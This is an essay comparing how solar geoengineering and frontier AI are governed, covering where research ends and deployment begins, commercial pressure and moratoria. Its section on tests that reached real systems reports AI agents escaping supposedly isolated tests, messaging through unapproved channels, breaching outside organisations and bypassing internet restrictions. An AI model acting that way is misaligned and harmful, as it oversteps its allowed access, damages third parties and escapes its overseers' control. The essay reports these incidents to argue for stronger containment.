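The Swedish Space Corporation and the city of Alameda could refuse geoengineering experiments without a special law, because researchers needed permission to use the launch site that one controlled and the pier that the other owned. Large training runs also happen in particular places, in data centres that need land, planning permission, water and a great deal of electricity.

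Local bodies do refuse data centres. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large planned data centre. Residents had objected to its demand for water and power in a desert. The developer then pursued the project outside the city, with a cooling system designed to use much less water. The council's refusal changed how the building would be cooled but did not affect what anyone would compute there.

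The Saami Council's objections were about global risks too, since a balloon test would have had no effect on the weather in Kiruna. The contrast between local data-centre disputes and global AI risks is therefore not enough to explain how the two fields differ. They differ in what the people who control the site can know. In Alameda, the council could look at one machine with one purpose and ask where the research was leading. A planning authority approves a data centre years before most of the models that will run in it exist. Even once the data centre is operating, the town cannot tell from outside whether anyone is training a model there.

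A refusal also does less to stop an AI company than it did to stop SCoPEx, which lost its launch site in Sweden and never flew. An AI developer can divide its work among several data centres or rent space in another state or country. A town that blocks a data centre also blocks its harmless uses. Opponents of AI could still slow the whole industry by contesting many sites at once, but this would limit the overall supply of computing power and could not target the models that cause concern.

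Alameda acted as a landlord, and a landlord can put almost any condition into a lease. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres. Developers would have had to evaluate the national-security implications of the models they built there, among other conditions. No other AI policy has come as close to using a site to govern what a model can do, but it relied on the government having staff who could check such an evaluation, and a town council has no such staff. President Trump revoked the order that July. Even if he hadn't, a developer that disliked the condition could have built on private land.

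## The line between research and deployment

Suppose a landlord leases a data centre to a developer for AI research only. The developer could train a model there, have its staff use the model to write software, and let a few selected customers try an early version. Its lawyers could plausibly call all of this research. A law that treats research more leniently than use needs a definition of research that settles such cases, and so does a moratorium that bans use but allows research.

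In the simplest definition, research is work done to find something out, and deployment is the use of a technology for its effects. A team that releases a kilogram of sulphur to track the plume is doing research, while a government that releases a million tons a year to cool the planet is deploying. But one activity can serve both purposes, and intentions are hard to check, so people have also tried to draw the line by place or scale.

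### Place, scale and purpose

*Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) describes a proposal by Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, to distinguish research by where it takes place. Indoor research would be ethically justifiable, while anything outdoors would need extra scrutiny. This rule is easy to apply to most projects, but harder to apply to ARIA's planned glider test, in which mineral dust would stay inside a container. The test would take place outdoors but affect the air no more than a laboratory experiment.

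In AI, "indoors" would mean in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from outside systems. The hard case is a model that only the company uses, on its own computers, but that helps write the code for a successor that outsiders will use.

Scale distinguishes research from deployment well for very small releases of particles, but less well for a test large enough to measure the climate's response. Such a test would cool the planet slightly even if scientists ran it only to learn something. For AI, the obvious measure of scale besides computation is the number of users. By that measure, a harmless quiz program with a million players is far larger than a model that 500 engineers are using to build the next frontier model.

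Distinguishing research from deployment by purpose comes closest to what the words mean, but people often have several purposes at once. Russ George wanted to sell carbon credits from his 2012 iron dumping, others involved hoped the plankton would feed salmon, and the project also collected data. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" when it launched the chatbot in November 2022. The company learned a great deal from watching people use ChatGPT, but the chatbot also had a million users within five days.

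### Can anyone test the climate's response?

In 2010 Robock and three colleagues argued that nobody could test how the climate would respond to stratospheric aerosols without using them at full scale. One reason is that a small test puts sulphur into clean air, while a lasting programme would add it to air that already held an aerosol cloud. The existing particles would grow, and larger particles cool less for their weight. Scientists would need a large and lasting cloud to measure how much this reduced the cooling.

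The other reason is that the weather varies so much. Pinatubo put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991 and clearly cooled the planet. Kasatochi put in roughly 1.5 million tonnes in 2008 and Sarychev roughly 2 million in 2009, and nobody could distinguish any effect from ordinary variation. A useful test would therefore have to be large and last for years. By then it might have weakened the monsoons that supply water and food to more than two billion people. It would also be hard to end, because stopping would cause termination shock and the businesses supplying it would lobby to continue.

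In *Can we test geoengineering?*, MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) tested the claim with twelve 500-year simulations in a climate model. They varied sunlight in regular cycles of 2 to 64 years, because a response with a known rhythm is easier to pick out from the noise than a small constant change. They concluded that a ten-year test could be informative with about a tenth of the forcing caused by doubling carbon dioxide. It could show, with 90 per cent confidence, that the climate's response over several decades was no more than 1.5°C above the estimate for a doubling.

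That is a loose limit, since the model's own estimate was 2.2°C. Measuring the response to within 25 per cent would take several decades, even with a much stronger test. Short tests would also give a misleading picture of rainfall. For each degree of global temperature change, the model's rainfall over India changed up to about seven times as much in a two-year cycle as over the long term. Some slow effects, such as changes in ocean circulation, would not show up at all.

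MacMynowski and colleagues refuted the strict version of Robock's claim by showing that scientists could learn something useful before full-scale use. But they accepted that their test could accurately be called "sub-scale deployment". Its forcing would be nearly forty times the upper limit that Parson and Keith later proposed. The line between research and deployment is therefore fairly clear for a release of a kilogram of particles, but it disappears at about the scale where scientists could start to answer the most important question about the climate.

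AI developers can learn much more before wide use than geoengineering researchers can, because they can privately test a few copies of the full-size model. But these tests cannot show what millions of users will try, how an economy will adapt, or how thousands of copies will behave together.

### Experiments on society

Stilgoe thinks people discover the effects of a new technology by living with it, so they should treat the technology itself as a social experiment. SPICE is the main example. Most earlier researchers had studied what aerosols would do to the climate and assumed that delivering them was cheap and feasible. SPICE's cancelled balloon test was meant to examine delivery. David Keith objected to it for that reason. He told the BBC that its only goal was to make delivery a little cheaper, and that nobody needed to solve that problem.

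Stilgoe also describes French field trials of genetically modified crops. Scientists ran thousands of these trials in the decade up to 1996 without attracting wide interest. Over the following decade, activists destroyed trial plots in a dispute that was less about the risks of the technique than about the future of farming. People can stop seeing an experiment as routine research even if the experiment has hardly changed. Stilgoe therefore doubts that scientists can agree on a size below which an experiment need not concern anyone else. A forum that grew out of the Royal Society's 2009 report tried to set such a threshold but could not agree on where it should be, or even whether to have one.

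If every technology is an experiment, the word "experiment" no longer helps anyone decide what to regulate. Stilgoe recognises this danger. He wants people outside science to have a say in what experiments are for and how scientists carry them out, but does not conclude that small tests need more control from above. His aim is reasonable, but an official can't use it to decide whether a particular team needs a permit. The idea that a technology is an experiment describes AI better than geoengineering. AI developers routinely release a model, watch what people do with it and then change it, whereas nobody has yet deployed an aerosol programme.

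In *Geoengineering Governance, the Linear Model of Innovation, and the Accompanying Geoengineering Approach*, Markusson and Wong (2015) trace the whole problem to the belief that technologies pass through fixed stages, from science to use. They cite a 2009 plan for aerosol injection that had five phases, from laboratory work to ending the programme, and did not discuss returning to an earlier one. Scholars of technology have criticised this belief since the 1970s, because users change technologies too and activities that are supposed to come later can come first. In frontier AI, customers' complaints influence the next round of training, and developers use the current model to help build the next. Stages can still be useful in a rule, but lawmakers have to choose where each one begins, just as they choose a legal driving age although nobody becomes a safe driver on a particular birthday.

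### Does research lead to use?

Even a clear line would not reassure people who fear that research builds momentum towards use. Scientists build careers in the field, companies acquire patents, and each successful test makes the next one easier to justify. Clive Hamilton objected to small experiments largely because of this fear, and it was also part of the Saami Council's objection to Harvard's balloon flight.

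The record in geoengineering gives this argument little support so far. SPICE, SCoPEx and the Alameda experiment all ended early, and no country has started a programme in the two decades since a 2006 paper by the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen revived interest in aerosol injection. Research can also turn up reasons to stop, though it can make geoengineering look more promising too. Stilgoe mentions the climate scientist Ken Caldeira, who set out to show with computer models that geoengineering was a bad idea and was surprised by how well it seemed to work. But the fact that research has not built momentum while budgets are small is only weak evidence about what would happen once someone had built a fleet of aircraft and hired people to run it.

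The pressure to move from research to deployment is much stronger in AI. Scientists can shelve an aerosol design at almost no cost, because deploying it would take a second and far larger investment. An AI company has made most of its investment in a model by the end of training, and it earns nothing from that model until somebody uses it. Companies do sometimes hold a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but this takes a deliberate decision, whereas a geoengineering design goes unused unless someone decides to deploy it.

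### How the London treaties define research

Governments have written one detailed test of what counts as legitimate geoengineering research. It covers ocean fertilisation, in which people add iron or other nutrients to the sea to feed plankton that take up carbon dioxide. Ocean fertilisation doesn't reflect sunlight, but it raises the same question of where research ends and deployment begins. In 2008 the parties to the London Convention and London Protocol, the two main treaties on dumping at sea, agreed that it should be allowed only for legitimate scientific research. In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding whether a project qualifies.

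IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010) on the Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization* (2010), published by the UN's shipping agency, sets four conditions that a proposal must meet before anyone considers its environmental effects:

1. The project should answer a question that adds to scientific knowledge, and its scientists should explain why other methods cannot answer it.
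2. Economic interests should not influence the project, and nobody should make a financial gain directly from the experiment or its outcomes.
3. Other scientists should review the proposal.
4. The team should commit to publishing its results in peer-reviewed journals and making its data public by a stated time.

A proposal that fails any of these must be revised before it can continue. The government in charge then examines the site, the likely effects and the monitoring plans. It consults interested parties, notifies countries that might be affected, and may approve the work only for a defined period and region. IMO's *Assessment Framework* sets no size threshold, so a project's scale does not affect whether it needs assessment, though a smaller project needs less detail.

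The ban on direct gain makes sense for this technology. A company that sells carbon credits has a reason to overestimate how much carbon the plankton absorb, and to keep adding iron whatever the damage. But a team may still pay for services such as ship hire, and the ban doesn't cover future income from patents. The patent that troubled SPICE would not by itself have violated the ban, although the team would have had to disclose it as a financial interest.

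Russ George's project clearly failed the research test, because he meant to sell credits from the experiment itself. The framework was two years old when he dumped the iron, and it did not stop him. The parties responded with a statement, reported by Marine Link, repeating that economic interests should not influence such work. In 2013 they adopted an amendment that would make the research test legally binding, but it is still not in force. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* lists only nine countries that had accepted the amendment by 2025.

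The parties have nevertheless kept and extended the test. In October 2026 they adopted frameworks for research on ocean fertilisation and two other ways of storing carbon in the sea, according to PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026). La Prensa's *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina* (2026) adds that the frameworks do not give commercial projects general authorisation. The test might one day apply to some solar geoengineering, since the IMO counts marine cloud brightening as marine geoengineering.

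### An AI company under the London test

A company that trains a frontier model to sell access to it would fail the second condition. It would have only a weak argument that its revenue is a future financial effect, like income from a patent, because a patent holder sells the right to use an idea, while the company sells what its experiment produced. Few developers publish their training data and methods in full, so the company would probably fail the fourth condition too, though it would be wrong to require full publication for a dangerous model.

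Much other AI research would pass. A university group that studies why a published model gives false answers, and publishes what it finds, earns nothing directly from the work. The same is usually true of a government institute. Safety research inside a company is harder to classify. A published study of how models conceal information may bring in no money, but a test that a model must pass before launch leads directly to sales.

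Under the London rules, a commercial project cannot qualify as research, and fertilisation that isn't research should not go ahead. If the same test were applied to AI, it would forbid nearly every frontier training run. A legislature might choose to do that, but it should not do so by accident through its definition of science. Whether a project is commercial is also a poor guide to its danger, because the same model would be no safer if a charity or an army trained it without selling anything.

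The condition would be more useful for deciding who may judge their own work. A developer with a direct financial interest in the result could lose any legal exemption for researchers, and would then have to follow the rules on use or accept an outside reviewer. A university studying a small model could keep the exemption. The London framework's default is also worth copying. Under it, a project does not count as legitimate research until somebody has shown that it is.

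### Using a model before releasing it

A successful training run produces a working model, whereas an aerosol experiment produces only measurements. The company that trained it can copy the model file in minutes and run thousands of copies the same day, limited mainly by how many chips it has.

The first users of a model are usually the company's own staff. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the new code it accepted in May 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that by August Claude was leading about a quarter of that work. Both figures are the company's own, and it used its own models to estimate the second, so they are not precise. They still show that a model can have large effects on a company's work before any customer sees it.

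Internal deployment could harm outsiders as well as the company's own systems. A flaw in code that a model writes can end up in a product, and a model that helps train its successor might pass on an unnoticed fault.

Most AI law still takes effect when a product reaches other people. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to its preamble, a developer's own model need not count as being on the market if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether using a model to write the code for the next commercial model meets that description. California is an exception because it requires developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use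 to the state, but it does not require them to get permission for that use.

Companies have a fair argument for keeping some freedom to use their models internally. Their engineers know the model's weaknesses, and a few weeks of supervised office work may reveal faults that no test would find. If a law made internal use as difficult as public release, companies might release models sooner and with less experience of them. These are reasons to regulate internal use more lightly than public release, while still treating it as deployment.

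### Tests that reached real systems

An undeployed model can still affect outsiders, as happened several times in 2026. In July, during an OpenAI test of cyberattack skills, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

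The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until four days later, on 20 July, that a test of its own agents had probably caused the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest breach was in April. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). In September an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed restrictions on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of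 India, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused other work.

The July cases came from hacking tests, in which developers want the models to attack something, so they are poor evidence of how often a model would break into other people's systems during ordinary office work. They are much better evidence about containment, because two leading developers who had strong reasons to avoid such a failure wrongly believed that their tests were isolated. A balloon that comes down in the wrong place can release only the kilogram it is carrying, but an agent that gets out of a test can keep acting until somebody notices and stops it.

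Containment can also work, as when the UK's AI Security Institute observed the same sort of behaviour on simulated targets. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, in a full simulation and without OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks. The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model.

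### A line that a rule could use

Public release comes too late to separate research from deployment in AI, because a model can do so much before it is released. A line based on purpose would put almost all frontier work on the same side. The amount of computation used to train a model can help a regulator choose which developers to watch, but it can't show when deployment begins, because it stays the same when a company starts using the finished model.

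The most workable line is a stricter version of the one between indoor and outdoor research. A model would count as under research while it could affect nothing outside the test and people used its output only to study it. It would count as deployed once it could act on live systems or anyone relied on its output for other work, such as writing a product's code or training another model. It would not matter whether the company had sold anything.

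Under this rule, releasing the ChatGPT preview was deployment, and so is using a model to write its successor's code. Training counts as research if the tasks are simulated, but not if the model has access to the live internet. An inspector could check much of this from access permissions and computer logs, without guessing at intentions. The rule would have to exempt models below some threshold of size or ability, or it would apply to every student who connected a small chatbot to the internet. It would not cover an engineer who learned a useful trick from a model under test and later used it elsewhere.

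The greater weakness of this line is that the Hugging Face agents were on the research side of it until their isolation failed. Research therefore needs rules too, so AI governance can't adopt the indoor exemption that Robock suggested for geoengineering. The 1976 American guidelines on recombinant DNA are a better model, because they governed work inside laboratories and required stronger containment for more hazardous experiments. An AI developer could likewise have to show an outside expert that a test was properly isolated before running a dangerous model in it. As under the London framework, the approval would last for a set period and cover only the systems it named. A developer that couldn't show the test was isolated would have to follow the rules for deployment from the start.

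## Private money and the pace of development

Proving that a test is isolated takes time. Delays hurt an AI company far more than they hurt a university balloon project, partly because AI companies have so much money to earn back.

POST counted $340 million of funding for solar geoengineering research from 2007 to 2025, half of it public. According to figures that the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (about $340 million every four hours), largely on AI infrastructure.

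The two figures are not directly comparable, because research funding pays largely for scientists' time, whereas capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment and leaves out most salaries. Much of the equipment will serve customers instead of training new models, and some of it has nothing to do with AI. But the gap is also wide in a narrower comparison. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. No single funder has put that much into solar geoengineering, according to SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026).

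Nobody knows exactly how much funding geoengineering has received. SRM360 counts $267 million through 2025. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026) found $128 million for 2020 to 2025, but it had amounts for fewer than half of the payments it knew about and thought the real sum was at least three to four times higher. Even four times $128 million would be less than a thousandth of what the technology companies planned to spend in one year.

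By SRM360's count, 29 per cent of solar geoengineering funding through 2025 was commercial, and almost all of that went to one company, Stardust. None of the $154 million publicly committed for later years is commercial. The field has one well-funded company and a much smaller one, Make Sunsets, so it is hardly an industry. The two companies are still a useful test of the field's governance, most of which was designed for academics.

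### Balloon launches for sale

Make Sunsets began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico and the United States in 2022, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*. It sells the launches to companies and individuals as "cooling credits", though it is unclear who buys them. The company claims 213 launches. If each balloon carried about a kilogram of gas, together they would produce a forcing of about 10⁻⁸ W/m², which is a hundredth of Parson and Keith's lower limit and too small to measure.

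Neither a size limit nor a voluntary code of conduct would stop Make Sunsets. The Mexican government responded by banning solar geoengineering over its territory, but the company could continue in the United States. It may run out of money before any American regulator stops its launches. In *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, Kloosterman (2026) reported in December that the company had 13 months of cash left.

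### Stardust's particles and its rules

Stardust has much larger ambitions. Three Israeli physicists founded it in 2023, registered it in Delaware and based it outside Tel Aviv, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). It raised $15 million in 2023 and another $60 million in October 2025, in a round led by Lowercarbon Capital, a climate technology investor. SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* notes that this $75 million is more than any government or philanthropic donor has invested in the field.

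The company is developing its own reflective particle, equipment to spread it from aircraft, and a monitoring system. It wants to sell all three to governments and have them ready to deploy by the end of the decade, according to SRM360's *For-Profit Startup Secures $60 Million for Climate Cooling Technology*. For its first high-altitude tests, it planned to draw stratospheric air into a modified jet and study the particles inside, releasing essentially nothing.

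In April 2026 Stardust published rules for itself. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) describes a 14-page white paper that calls for materials safe for people and the environment, systems that operators can scale up or down, and precise monitoring. Stardust also published guiding principles, which it called a voluntary code of conduct. Its leaders have consistently said they would allow the technology to be used only if a national government decided it was safe and necessary.

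In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, Talati objected that nobody independent would check whether Stardust kept to its principles, and added, "You can't claim a commitment to transparency while keeping your particle secret." Marianna Linz is head of research at Reflective, a non-profit that wants to speed up work on aerosol injection. She found many of the principles reasonable but thought Stardust was already breaking them, because it had shared nothing specific about its research. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, promised to disclose the particle within months.

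He did so in May, in papers not yet peer-reviewed. The particles consist of amorphous silica, a common food additive, and calcium carbonate, the material Harvard had planned to release. In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, David Keith praised the work on coatings but thought the dispersal method was still a few orders of magnitude short of practical use. Ali Akherati, also of Reflective, pointed out that Stardust had made its chemical measurements at room temperature. In the stratosphere, sulphuric acid would condense on the particles and give them much the same surface as the sulphate droplets they are meant to improve on.

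Outsiders could find these weaknesses because Stardust published its work, which apparently no law required. But Stardust chose when to publish, and did so only after raising its money and designing its particle. DSG's *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM* argues that self-written rules also do harm by shifting attention from who should write the rules to whether the company meets its own. The same could happen with the safety frameworks that California's AI law requires.

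Critics disagree about what should replace Stardust's approach. Cynthia Scharf of the Centre for Future Generations wants the research to be publicly funded, with no commercial involvement. The Cambridge geographer Mike Hulme thinks scientists who called for more research gave private speculators their justification. Craig Segall, a former California air regulator, could accept companies as public contractors if governments set the terms. Yedvab answers that governments may need the technology in ten years, and that it would be irresponsible not to have it ready. That is a reasonable case for the research, but it does not show that a company should own the result.

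### Who would own the particle?

Stardust has applied for a patent. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from filing, in return for publishing how it works. Patent offices generally publish an application after 18 months. Until then, secrecy has legal advantages, because in Europe an inventor who publishes before filing usually loses the right to a patent. This may partly explain Stardust's silence.

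A patented particle could leave a government dependent on one supplier. An aerosol programme would run for decades, and stopping it suddenly would risk termination shock, so the supplier could raise its price knowing that the government could not easily leave. The government could instead switch to sulphate, which nobody owns, and American law lets the federal government use a patented invention without permission if it pays compensation. But a patent may not contain all the practical knowledge needed to make and spread the particles.

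Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations climate adviser, wrote recommendations for Stardust in 2024. In SRM360's *Governance recommendations for Stardust*, he called private intellectual property one of the more controversial parts of the company's approach. He also wanted Stardust to appoint an outside advisory group and publish a code of conduct. Two years later he was still asking how Stardust's patents would serve the public interest, as the company's principles promised. Yvette Ramos and Filipe Duarte Santos of the University of Lisbon are less concerned. They found the company's papers unusually detailed and concluded that patents were not central to its strategy, though they could not read the patent application.

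AI developers rely more on secrecy than on patents to protect their models. A patent owner must publish a description of the invention, and the patent eventually expires, but a company can keep its training methods secret indefinitely. In this respect, a geoengineering company with a patent would leave the public better informed than most frontier AI companies do.

### When restraint costs money

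The argument that private money weakens governance has four premises:

1. Most of the tools used in geoengineering research depended on scientists agreeing to wait, disclose their plans or stop.
2. Agreeing was cheap while nobody could sell the result.
3. A company that expects revenue loses money when it waits, and may lose an advantage when it discloses.
4. People are less likely to keep a voluntary rule when it becomes expensive.

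It follows that tools which relied on cheap restraint become weaker once companies can sell the result.

The second premise needs some qualification, because the SPICE and SCoPEx scientists lost years of work. But they had no waiting customers, and no investors lost money. Stardust's investors will earn a return only if somebody buys the technology. Legal Planet's *Should private firms be involved in cooling the planet* (2025) compares this with drug trials, where companies have an enormous financial interest in favourable results. An academic who found that a new particle damaged the ozone layer could publish this and move on to other work, but the same finding might ruin Stardust. In AI, Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause supports the fourth premise.

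One objection is that a company may need legitimacy to sell anything. Stardust can sell only to governments, and few are likely to buy. Kim Zou, who runs a market research firm, told E&E News that most climate investors see no opportunity in geoengineering because it has no commercial market (*Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions*). The British government announced in September 2026 that it did not support deployment, according to DSG. Yedvab has said that Stardust would work only with governments that have adequate regulation. A government that wanted to buy could first demand open data and independent tests.

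But Stardust needs to persuade only one government, and not necessarily its public. Edward Parson expects officials to judge the company's claims under a non-disclosure agreement. Legal Planet also mentions reports that a lobbying firm Stardust hired failed to make a required disclosure. Lazard (2026) observes in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing geoengineering to gain a strategic edge. A government buying the technology with that aim would have little reason to insist on openness.

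Liability may give governments more leverage over geoengineering companies. A company that spread particles around the world could be blamed for a drought on another continent, and no start-up could pay for the damage. It would probably want a government to cover or limit its liability. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1957, when Congress limited operators' liability because companies were reluctant to build reactors without such protection. Operators had to hold a license and carry insurance. A government could set similar conditions for Stardust before any deployment. Governments have less of this leverage over AI companies, because those companies already sell to millions of people and businesses without such protection.

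The argument applies mainly to voluntary restraint. Drug companies lose possible sales throughout a clinical trial, yet they wait for years because the law forbids them and their rivals to sell an unapproved medicine. Since 1984, American law has also let them recover up to five years of patent life lost to testing and review. Expected revenue therefore makes a voluntary code much less reliable, but companies will still accept an expensive delay if they have no choice and their competitors have to wait too.

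### Reykjavik

People also want to move faster for reasons other than profit. On 12 and 13 October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents attended the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit in Reykjavik. The host, ARC (Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies), is part of a non-profit organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, and most of the sponsors listed in ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* are philanthropic. Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026) wrote beforehand in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026* that the summit's organisers hoped participants would agree on shared priorities.

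Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Joshua Elliott, who directs ARC, told the reporter that the world had passed every reasonable threshold at which existing climate policy could lead to a safe future. Anyone who believes this will find it hard to accept a review that takes years.

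DSG helped run a session on ethics and transparency. Its *Big ambitions, bigger questions* describes a tension between the need for credible governance and pressure from "some actors" to speed up research with fewer constraints. It also observes that newcomers with large financial and technical interests were entering the field quickly, while people from the Global South were a small share of those present. The organisers had offered travel funding, but Reykjavik is expensive and hard to reach from much of the world.

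DSG is building a governance platform, so it is not a neutral observer. It did not name the people who wanted fewer constraints, and they may not have come from companies. Renaissance Philanthropy's Arctic Stabilization Initiative hopes to raise $60 million for research on thinning the clouds that trap heat over the Arctic, including field experiments within a few years. A donor who fears a climate disaster may be as impatient as an investor who wants a return, though the donor can give up on a failed idea without losing future sales.

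### Thirty new leaders during one review

Commercial geoengineering is still slow by the standards of AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' results on many tests into a single capability index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median time for which a model led this index was seven weeks. SCoPEx was under review for about four years, from the creation of its committee in 2019 to the team's decision to suspend the project in late 2023. If the lead changed every seven weeks, the number of changes during such a review would be:

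4 years × 52 weeks ÷ 7 weeks ≈ 30

The same calculation gives these results for other periods in geoengineering:

| Period | Length | Changes of AI leader |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's sea ice experiment, from the committee's advice to the decision | 9 days | Probably none |
| SPICE, from the panel's meeting to cancellation | 11 months | About 7 |
| SCoPEx, from the committee's creation to the decision to suspend | About 4 years | About 30 |
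| Stardust, from its founding to its target for being ready to deploy | Nearly 7 years | About 50 |

These figures are rough because they treat a median as an average. If a few models led for much longer than seven weeks, the average lead would be longer and there would be fewer changes. With an average of ten weeks, there would be about 21 changes during the SCoPEx review. A new leader may also be only slightly better than the last and no more dangerous, so regulators would not need 30 full reviews. But by the end of a four-year review, the model they started with would be long out of date.

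SCoPEx is also a harsh standard, because its committee started from nothing, whereas ARIA's already existed when the sea ice experiment needed a decision. Even for that experiment, the earlier assessments and talks with local communities took much longer than nine days.

### Could governance keep up?

An AI regulator would save the most time by having a standing body of reviewers. It would hire technical staff, get them security clearance and arrange access to developers' computers before any model needed a review.

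If-then rules set in advance, like those in company safety frameworks, would also help. Reviewers would then only have to decide whether a model had produced a given test result, not argue about what to do while the company lost money. Such rules can miss a new danger, so reviewers would still need the power to stop and investigate something unexpected.

Seven weeks is too short for a review to decide whether companies should build systems that do most of their own research, or how much risk the public should bear for the benefits. A legislature could settle such questions for a whole class of models and revisit them every year or two, leaving reviewers to check whether each new model belonged to that class. The Saami Council similarly wanted a decision on whether outdoor aerosol tests are acceptable before anyone considered one team's balloon.

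Even a well-prepared review body cannot speed up evidence that takes a long time to gather, such as uplift studies. If reviewers need this evidence before each model is released, development has to slow down. How much it slows depends on what the company is allowed to do while it waits.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 26 weeks, and each one needs an eight-week review. If the review delays only public release, customers receive each model eight weeks later but still get a new one every 26 weeks. If the company also has to wait before using the model to build its successor, the cycle grows to 34 weeks, and the company would finish about six models in four years instead of eight.

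The longer cycle would give reviewers more time, but it would also set the company back more. If every developer faced the same eight-week wait, though, most would keep their place relative to their rivals. A company with a seven-week lead would lose it only if a competitor could avoid the review, for example by training and releasing its models in a country that did not require one.

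## Moratoria, taboos and the actor who goes ahead alone

A company that moves abroad to avoid a review may gain a few weeks on its rivals, but it would gain much more if they had agreed to stop altogether. Whether a halt works therefore depends on who has joined it, what happens to anyone who breaks it, and how much harm a single outsider could do.

People use the word "moratorium" loosely for four arrangements, all of which have been tried or proposed for geoengineering. A taboo is unwritten, and scientists avoid the subject because their colleagues would disapprove. A moratorium in the strict sense is an agreed halt that ends once certain conditions are met. A non-use agreement has no conditions for ending, because its supporters never want anyone to use the technology. A legal ban carries penalties and can be temporary or permanent.

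### How a taboo ended and a moratorium began

Before 2006, climate scientists published very little on geoengineering. Many worried that discussing a technical remedy would weaken support for cutting emissions. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, counts one or two papers a year before 2006 and more than 50 a year by 2009. Heninger credits the change to Paul Crutzen's 2006 paper on sulphur injection. Crutzen had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, so nobody could easily accuse him of not caring about the atmosphere.

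The timing supports Heninger's explanation but does not prove it. Public concern about climate change was also growing in those years and would probably have led to more papers anyway. Still, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko had suggested putting sulphur in the stratosphere in 1974, and scientists had mostly left the idea alone for three decades.

A taboo needs no treaty or inspectors. But it has no procedure for making exceptions or deciding when it should end, and one respected scientist can break it by publishing.

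In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, adopted a moratorium on geoengineering. The convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces the text. While the world lacks effective regulation of geoengineering, governments should ensure that no geoengineering activity that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for it and people have considered the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks. The decision exempts small-scale scientific studies if they take place in a "controlled setting", are needed to gather specific data, and have their possible effects thoroughly assessed beforehand.

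The decision only "invites" governments to consider this guidance, and the United States has never ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity. The convention's secretariat twice asked governments what they had done to follow the guidance, and in 2016 the parties noted that very few had replied. ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, reports that the parties reaffirmed the moratorium in 2024 and urged governments to implement it.

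People still disagree about what the moratorium forbids. Church (2026), writing for the Center for International Environmental Law, argues in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that it already rules out experiments as well as deployment. Alemanno and Sugiyama (2026), in *Regulating the Unthinkable*, call it a "hotly contested" de facto moratorium. Church's reading seems too broad, since the moratorium explicitly exempts some research. But the exemption may cover very little outdoor work, because particles drifting away from a balloon are not obviously in the controlled setting it requires.

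### Calls for permanent non-use

In January 2022 a group of academics proposed an international agreement never to use solar geoengineering. Their campaign, the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, argues that present international institutions cannot govern planetary deployment fairly or effectively. It asks governments for five commitments: no public funding to develop the technology, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment, and no support for geoengineering as a policy option in international bodies. The agreement would not forbid climate research in general.

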